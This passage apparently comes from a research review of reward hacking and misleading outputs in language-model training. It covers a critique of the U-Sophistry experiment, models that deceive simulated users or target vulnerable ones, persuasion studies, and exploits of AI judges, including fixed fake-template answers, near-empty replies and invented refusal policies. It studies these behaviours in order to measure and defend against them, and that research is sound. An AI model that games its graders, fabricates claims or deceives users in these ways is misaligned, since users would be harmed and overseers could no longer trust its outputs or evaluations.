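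The programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small, separately named pieces of code) and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on testing. They had fewer of the obvious weak points that raters look for first, too. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can sell a 25-rouble ticket to everyone in a queue, when each person pays with a 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. The initial model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and raters easily spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't contain this mistake, and it passed all five tests that a rater wrote for it.

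### Unintended and intended misleading behaviour

Wen and colleagues call their finding "U-Sophistry", where the U means unintended by the developers. They contrast it with intended sophistry, where researchers deliberately make a model misleading through its instructions, training examples or rewards. As an example of the intended kind, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so, for people who audit models to practice on. Researchers can use such a model to test whether an audit works, but not to estimate how often ordinary training would produce anything similar.

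Wen and colleagues argue that methods for detecting intended deception may fail on the unintended kind. They tried a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its output is bad. In earlier work at Anthropic, a probe had almost perfectly identified the incorrect programs of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave in certain circumstances. Wen and colleagues' probe also worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

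This may reflect the model's knowledge more than the quality of the probe. A sleeper agent writes bad code on command, so its internal activity probably differs between good and bad code. A small model that has failed to solve a problem may have no internal sign that its program is wrong, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect, however misleading the program is to people.

### The missing stories

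In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) criticize the experiment. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, as Carroll describes in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* for models trained on users' thumbs-up. But they doubt that this experiment shows how much misleading behavior ordinary training with hired raters produces.

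They had planned to extend the work, and began by running the original code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the published results, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the initial model they had released already chose "B" for 88.5% of questions.

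The model may have always answered "B" because the code cut the stories too short. Llama 2, the model used for reading, can take in 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too few for many of the stories, and the code cut the text much further, to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle each question. GPT-4o judged that they did not in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. It was a reasonable judge of this, since it correctly answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions when it had the whole story.

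The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The setup was like training an assistant to give advice about a thirty-page lease when the assistant has read only the first page and its grader has never seen the lease.

The shortened stories didn't make the questions impossible to answer, though. GPT-4o judged whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, and a model can beat chance with less evidence than that. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the reading model became more accurate. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something about which answers were right. A reward model without access to the story gave it little incentive to learn this.

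The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, and that missing instructions may have encouraged complicated code that covers extra possibilities. Either could make programs harder for people to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, and they didn't retrain the programming model.

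### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in far longer texts, required the model to reason before answering, and gave the reward model new instructions for judging. Another run kept the new model and instructions but again left out part of the story.

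| Run | Text available | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Model sees the opening, reward model sees nothing | About 52% | About 50% |
| All changes | Both see the full story | 49% | 72% |
| New model and instructions only | Model sees the opening, reward model sees nothing | Not stated | Close to guessing |

The critics' appendix gives the rise in the corrected run as 36% to 70%, but the rise is large by either account. Access to the story accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training made the model more accurate.

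The results don't support everything that Chandna and colleagues conclude from them. They attribute the exploitation of the reward model "entirely" to the missing text in their summary. But they define exploitation as the reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition it had already disappeared in the run where the text was still missing. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have had some effect, and they didn't test these separately. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, even though the model is then earning more for answers that are no better.

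The corrected reward model also had more information than a hurried person would. It had the full story, along with instructions to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust any quotation that a checking tool had not matched to the text. The run shows that this kind of reward can teach a model to answer correctly, but not what a model would learn from the preferences of raters who had skimmed the story for three minutes.

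Most importantly, no people judged the new outputs. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would generally have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people. But a model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. After the corrected training, 28% of answers were still wrong. If people had approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen slightly, from 21% to 18%, because there were fewer wrong answers. The remaining mistakes would still have been much harder to catch. Only a new study with human raters could show whether the mistakes did become more convincing.

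The critics had practical reasons to stop where they did. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the critics had an academic budget. In a later version of the critique, published in ICLR Blogposts, they describe their experimental evidence as partial but argue that the bugs alone are enough to put the conclusions in doubt.

### The reply

Chandna and colleagues had contacted Wen about a year before publishing, and their forum post includes a reply from the original team. The team says the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to imitate flawed human supervision, but that nobody instructed the models to deceive people, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They argue that using a reward a model can exploit doesn't make the exploitation intentional, because human preferences and standard automatic scores can be exploited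 too. They also grant that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line in different places.

On the shortened texts, the reply points out that common training software also cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford the computing power of the leading laboratories. This is a fair point about smaller developers, but a setup that removes the answer to almost nine questions in ten is extreme, and most developers who noticed it would try to fix it.

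The reply also defends withholding the story from the reward model on the grounds that real raters don't have time to check a long document for every answer, and that earlier studies of debate between AI systems used judges who hadn't read the text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that marked genuine quotations. Another difficulty for this defence is that Wen and colleagues' own raters had access to the story, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgement it was supposed to imitate.

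The original paper presented the training as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasted it with rewards that researchers had designed to be exploitable. It didn't mention that the reward model never had access to the stories or that the model being trained was given only their openings, so readers couldn't have known how little chance the model had to learn correct answers. Later papers still cite the finding without this qualification. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, credits Wen and colleagues with demonstrating that RLHF can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate.

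### Which findings survive

The dispute affects the human results least, because Chandna and colleagues found faults in how the models were trained, not in how people judged the outputs. The raters had the passage, had passed a screening and didn't know which model had written an argument, yet they approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. This is more worrying because the arguments came from a small model that had never been trained on those raters' verdicts.

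The cause is in doubt. The reading result shows what can happen when a model can rarely find the right answer and its grader can't check. It is weak evidence about training in which the model has the information it needs, and the corrected run suggests that such training can make a model much more accurate instead. The increase of 24 percentage points in the false positive rate isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary RLHF.

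But some real tasks may resemble the flawed setup. A model may not know the answer to a hard scientific question, and its raters may have no practical way to check its response. The faults in the code can be seen as an accidental simulation of that situation. The experiment is therefore relevant to the hardest tasks, though it can't show how common such tasks are in training.

The programming result is more reliable, because most problem descriptions were complete and even the critics doubt that truncation explains most of it. Its weaknesses are the small number of raters and a reward that consisted of two easy tests. It shows that training on a shallow check can produce programs that pass other shallow checks, including checks that people wrote themselves.

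### How bad the approved outputs were

The reading task gives little evidence of how bad the approved answers were. The wrong option may be a tempting misreading or completely contradict the story, and nobody graded how bad the arguments were. An informed judge would consider an invented quotation clearly bad, but Wen and colleagues didn't report how many of the approved answers contained one.

The programming task gives more information about how bad the outputs were, because Wen and colleagues report the share of test cases passed by each program in several illustrative pairs they chose. Both programs in each pair were wrong, but raters recognized only the initial model's program as wrong and accepted the trained model's.

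| Tests passed by initial program | How raters caught it | Tests passed by trained program | What happened in the raters' own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | It failed their first test | 26.8% | It passed all four |
| 34.2% | It failed their first test | 44.7% | It passed all three |
| 58.1% | They saw that it left out a condition | 32.6% | It passed all three |
| 58.3% | They could easily find the error in its clearly organised code | 26.8% | It passed all of them |

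In the last two pairs, the approved program was much worse than the rejected one. The rater in the first pair was completely sure that a program failing almost three-quarters of the official tests was correct. For problems with a yes-or-no answer, like the one about the cinema queue, a program that always printed "NO" might do as well. The approved programs in these two pairs are the only outputs in the experiment that we can confidently call both egregious and highly rated.

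Four chosen examples can't show how common such programs were among those that people approved. Wen's *MisleadLM-code* (2024) makes the trained programming model public, so other researchers could have new raters judge its programs and report how many of the approved ones fail most of their tests.

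## Experiments that train models to win approval or persuade

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether an answer was correct. Other researchers have trained models to satisfy people, to win their votes or business, or to change their minds. In most of these experiments, language models stood in for people during training, because training needs thousands of judgements and because rewarding a model for misleading real people could harm them. A simulated audience can show what a model learns if people respond in a certain way, but not whether they do. Some researchers therefore also tested their models' outputs on real people.

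### A shop assistant trained on customer satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, created an online shop in which customers can't see a product's features and have to ask an AI assistant that has the full list. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. During training, a larger language model played the customers. It compared two conversations with the assistant and chose the more satisfying one before learning whether the product met its needs.

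True quality is easy to measure here. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a suitable product scores 1 if it is the cheapest suitable one and less if the customer overpaid. During training, simulated satisfaction rose while the average value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. In one conversation, no television had 8K resolution, but the trained assistant told the customer that two did.

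Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to play the customer. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Half used a second assistant trained on judgements that the simulated customers made after seeing how the purchase turned out.

| Result with real people | Assistant trained on satisfaction before the outcome | Assistant trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
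|---|---|---|
| Rating before people knew the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once they knew it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of their decisions | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's initial ratings of the two assistants were almost equal, although the first assistant left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Among those users, initial ratings had no detectable relation to the value of their decisions. Anyone with the feature list would call a false answer to the customer's only important question clearly bad. So real people gave fairly good marks, though not top marks, to a model that often produced egregious answers.

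The harm was mild, since a customer can return a television, and these customers were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had assigned. Nobody tested the assistant on people before its training, so the evidence that training made it worse comes only from the simulation.

In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues looked at what one of these models told customers about the cheapest product. They varied the information in the assistant's own list about the feature the customer wanted.

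| What the assistant's list said | Assistant claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. This model was given the list, whereas Wen and colleagues' reading model usually had no way to determine the right answer. To test whether the model could still identify which products had the feature after training, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and compared the probability it gave each answer with what it told customers. They conclude that it could, but that it no longer reported this reliably.

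They call such claims "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth, and measure it with an index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An honest model that is sometimes mistaken has a low index, and so does a consistent liar, because each model's claims depend on the probabilities it gives. Training on satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. The index doesn't measure harm, since a model that promised every customer every feature would have an index near 1 even if nearly all the products had those features.

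After training, an answer that misled the customer with literally true statements lowered the value of the decision by 0.89, compared with 0.49 before. An example from another setting is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. This comparison relies on an AI judge's labels, which usually matched those of the majority of human labellers, but the labellers barely agreed with one another.

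### Users who reward harmful answers

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on this kind of feedback from simulated users. They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
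|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | Say the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Good experiences after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
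| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme opinions |

These are some of the worst outputs in any of the training experiments, and an informed judge would readily call encouragement to take drugs egregious. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another developer learned it too. But the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting about harmful decisions is unrealistic, because users who went ahead had a good time and then gave more generous ratings. The experiment shows that earlier safety training gives little protection if ratings favour harm, but it can't show how often real ratings favour it.

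Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and gave everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

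In a hypothetical example, 80% of ordinary users approve of sensible advice and 5% approve of harmful encouragement. Among the 2% of users who are vulnerable, 30% approve of sensible advice and 95% approve of harmful encouragement.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 6.8% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.3% |

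Targeting vulnerable users earns the highest approval, but only by 1.3 percentage points, so a developer could mistake the gain for a small improvement. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the harm either, since the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were vulnerable.

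Two safeguards had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first added ordinary safety examples, which made up to three-quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but it talked users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter had left errors that are harder to recognise and that a checker tends to miss.

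Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How users differ from hired raters

A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings replaces hired raters, or annotators, with users. According to Williams and colleagues, the main difference is that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses common enough to raise its average rating. In the invented example, a model that couldn't tell the users apart would give sensible advice, because that would score 79.0% and the alternative 6.8%. In contrast, a user's messages, and any memory of earlier conversations, contain clues about what that user will reward. Annotators who chat with the model themselves also reveal such clues.

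Annotators follow written instructions and judge answers on somebody else's behalf, whereas users mostly report whether they are pleased or annoyed. A user who wanted support for a theft can be satisfied with a terrible answer and give it a thumbs-up, but hired raters would probably reject it. The false booking, however, would fool any rater, paid or not, who couldn't see that the tool had failed.

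The user also has to live with the result, which makes user feedback riskier to train on because a successful exploit harms the person who rewarded it. But the user may also discover the mistake, as the shoppers did when their average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, whereas an annotator rarely learns what happened next. User feedback could therefore be better than an annotator's if developers collected it after the consequences were known, though some harms never become obvious to the user.

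Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, so they treat Wen and colleagues' results as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users. This seems right for flattery and emotional dependence but is less certain for facts, because users sometimes know more than annotators. A tenant who has already argued with her landlord about a clause in her lease won't believe an assistant that overlooks it. The estimate also depends on Wen and colleagues' experiment, and the cause of its results is disputed.

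### Political persuasion with real people

The largest experiment with real people measured belief instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted with language models instructed to argue for a particular position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

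Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chat model then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect (best-of-n sampling). With open models, this method increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. An AI system with web search checked the claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

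Accuracy fell more when Hackenburg and colleagues used the most persuasive instruction, which was to give plenty of facts and evidence. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
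| Inaccurate share of claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims (number × share) | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The number of claims, rather than their falsehood, may have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. Conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive, and after accounting for the total, the number of false claims made no detectable difference. Perhaps a model that has to produce 22 facts in a short conversation runs out of true ones, and the falsehoods are a by-product. But people who change their minds after such a conversation have still heard six or seven inaccurate claims, which evidently didn't make them dismiss the whole argument.

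An informed judge might well call a conversation with that many inaccurate claims bad, but it's hard to say how bad, because "inaccurate" covers everything from a distorted statistic to a complete invention. Participants also never rated the conversations, and someone can shift their opinion while finding the chatbot tiresome, or enjoy an argument without changing their mind. They talked for seven turns on average although they could have stopped after two, which is a weak sign that they didn't dislike it. The experiment is good evidence that optimising for persuasion can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show whether people would give inaccurate conversations high marks.

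### Competing for an audience

Businesses and campaigns have reasons to train models to win over customers and voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each text. Both training methods used the winning versions, and one also used the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

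El and Zou report some alarming increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in social media posts, but the underlying rates, as judged by GPT-4o, are much less alarming. The table shows these rates for the method that used comments.

| Fault | Qwen model, before and after | Llama model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Candidate's statement contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
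| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Post encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Disinformation fell in one case. The summary of results also combines figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the method without comments, where deceptive marketing rose only 5.7%.

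For one set of texts, real people compared pitches from the Llama model before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Falsehoods can't explain much of this preference. Only about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so even if people had chosen every one of those, it would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to an even split. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that were more appealing without misrepresenting the product.

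The published examples are also fairly mild. One pitch says a watch case is made of silicone, a material the product description doesn't mention. One post gives a bombing's death toll as 80 when the source said at least 78. Such errors can matter, and the first might break consumer law, but few people would call them egregious. The experiment suggests that competing for an audience makes small falsehoods somewhat more common, but it provides little evidence about severe ones.

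### Rewarding convincing wrong solutions

Unlike the researchers above, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, directly rewarded a model for being wrong, to test how convincing wrong answers could become. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned rewards in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included solutions from earlier rounds.

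The first verifiers were easy to fool. In one problem, someone sells 60% of 120 glasses of lemonade, and the task is to find how many are left. An early sneaky solution included speculation about the seller's motives and a claim that women who sell lemonade often have large families. The verifier gave it a high score, but any person would immediately reject it.

Two rounds later, the errors had become more subtle. In one problem, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gets every step right except the division, where it gives 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. The better verifier had not stopped the model from finding convincing errors, but errors like this one are much less severe than the lemonade essay. Another solution from the same round still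 made an obvious error, giving November 11 days.

Kirchner and colleagues also showed people sneaky solutions and gave them one minute to judge each. The raters judged most correctly, but their accuracy fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this was a flawed pilot study. It had only ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The trend is therefore weak evidence that errors that fool a small model also fool people.

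The main study was larger, with 75 raters, 45 seconds per solution and nearly 16,000 judgements, but it didn't include the sneaky solutions. As training progressed, raters became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging those from a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. So raters can start making more mistakes even when the model wasn't trained to win their approval.

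### Faults that accompany good answers

Raters can also reward a fault even when they correctly pick the better answer. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers to certain requests tended to mention "AI" for no reason, while its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When people made the comparisons, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

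The people were right to prefer the better answers, but a comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's comparisons learned to favor the word "AI" itself. When two answers were otherwise similar, it scored the one with the word higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%.

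An unnecessary word is harmless, so Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test with nine other biases, including sexism, praise of military strength, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation. Selection increased all nine. Readers would call some of these answers egregious, but GPT-4.1 made all the comparisons, and people took part only in the test with the harmless word. Human raters might have rejected a well-written sexist answer, or chosen it because the alternative was useless.

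The effect depends on the link between the fault and answer quality. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without "AI" equally good, selection no longer increased mentions of the word. When the answers with the word were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 still raised its frequency from 11% to 33%. Independent reward models that weren't biased toward the word didn't prevent the increase, because they also chose the better answers. Three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features didn't solve the problem either. In reinforcement learning, two of them slowed the spread of the word, but the answers also improved less.

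Hahm and colleagues created the link on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training would produce one. If it did, more careful raters would not necessarily help, since the raters' choices were already correct. Raters would need a way to report that even the better of two answers was flawed.

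## Exploits of AI judges and reward models, and whether they carry over to people

Software can score millions of outputs cheaply, so researchers can optimise against a reward model or an AI judge much harder than they could against people. The exploits they find are more extreme than anything in the experiments with human raters. Few of these studies tested whether people would fall for the same outputs.

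### Scores that rise while quality falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers optimised several models against the same reward model to different degrees and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries that it scored lower.

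*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because precise measurements with people would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

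They measured optimisation pressure by K, the average logarithm of how much likelier the chosen outputs have become. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of K, they found that the gold score follows

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly errors in the smaller reward model reduce it. For best-of-n, the formula predicts that quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if quality peaked at the best of 10 answers, the gain would be gone at the best of about 740. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

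Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Penalizing drift from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The gold model was trained on human ratings, so it stands in for R-human, not for true quality. The curve falls because of outputs that the small reward model overrates but the gold model does not. An output that both models overrated would keep its high gold score, so it would count as an improvement in the experiment.

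Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same rise and fall in quality with newer models and AI judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that quality doesn't always fall, for instance when a judge overrates every output by the same amount. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

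Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings to predict the start of the curve. Their forecast is A√K + B × K, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula. A measures how well the automatic score tracks human ratings, and B measures whether the improvement speeds up or fades. They estimated both from 30% of the rated items and predicted human ratings on the rest better than they could with A alone. But they tested this only up to K = 0.10, and choosing the better of two answers gives a K of about 0.19. A developer therefore can't use the method to predict where strong optimisation will start to do harm. There is also no exact rule for how many ratings would prevent that harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but didn't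 find a formula for its effect.

### High scores for empty answers

Developers often compare models on automatic benchmarks, where an AI judge marks the answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "model" that returned the same text for every question, and GPT-4 marked its answers.

| Benchmark | Fixed text | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
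| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The text imitated the layout of the form used to present material to the judge, GPT-4, which then misidentified the question and the answers. Fixed texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, so the exploit relied on this error and not on a general preference for empty answers. Zheng and colleagues designed the text for this purpose and improved it by automatic search, so we can infer little from the result about what ordinary training would produce.

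*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another exploit, discovered by accident while training a model with an AI judge that compared each answer with the correct one. The model's answers shrank to short stock phrases with no solution in them, and the judge marked them correct. The researchers then tried ten nearly empty answers, some only one character long, on other judges. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time, though their rates were higher for some answers and question sets.

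These outputs are about as bad as an output can be, but the weakness was easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these openings as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the empty answers, including kinds that weren't in its training data, and it agreed with people about ordinary answers as often as the best other judges did.

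### Refusals and formatting

Liu and colleagues also trained language models against judges that reason before scoring. These judges had learned from the reasoning of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, which supplied the gold score. The gold score kept rising with the training score, which at first looked like a solution to overoptimisation.

The researchers read roughly 100 outputs of a model based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had learned to refuse. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that a policy forbade such essays, then invented the policy and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The outputs consistently followed this pattern, and the gold judge gave them high scores despite warnings in its instructions.

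The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini did. On a set of hard technical and reasoning tasks, it won only 39%. The outputs are egregious, since the user asked for an essay and didn't get one. They also show that checking one AI judge with another is risky, because a rising score from the second judge can mean that the same trick works on both.

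Other models have learned to change how an answer looks. *When the Judge Gets Played*, a 2026 blog post by Jinyan Su, describes 16 training runs, one of which went wrong. After about 400 steps in that run, a small Qwen model's judged accuracy on factual questions rose from about 5% to about 95%. The judge, GPT-4o, had access to the correct answers. In a later check of 150 questions at the end of training, it accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the correct one. By this test, 85% of the accepted answers were wrong. (The post's opening summary applies the 6.7% to the accepted answers, but its table gives the figure for all answers.) The post doesn't explain why the judge accepted so many fewer answers in the later check.

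The model had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections. To test whether formatting alone could raise the judge's acceptance rate, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure other models' answers without changing their content. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, then accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more of them. This is good evidence of a bias, although the rewriting might also have corrected a few answers. A stronger rewriting model produced larger gains, which is consistent with that possibility. The problem didn't recur after Su switched to a judge with much shorter instructions.

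Wording, like layout, can affect a judge's verdict. Wahi reports that changing one system's instructions raised a judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the defects it reported were no more likely to be real than before.

### Mistakes that convince several judges

People can easily recognise empty answers and refusals. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied wrong answers that look like right ones. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the ones it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

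Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers that got through after training were tidy and slightly shorter than before, unlike the padded answers in Su's case, but they contained arithmetic errors. Using a panel didn't solve the problem. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once, the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers.

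The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong. Acceptance can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is right 80% of the time can look at most 20 percentage points better than it is. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 points. On a set of factual questions where the model was 89% accurate, Zhou found no exploitation. Even at low accuracy, the effect appeared in only three of five runs when the experiment was repeated with a Gemma model.

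On these problems, telling the judge to recompute the answer while looking at the model's solution still let 72% of wrong answers through. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut this to about 1%.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the same defence on programming tasks with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches of eight, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them with a widely used evaluation package, and the two highest-scoring programs were the starting point for the next batch. Each score also depended on tests visible during the search. Gozel counted how many of 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests.

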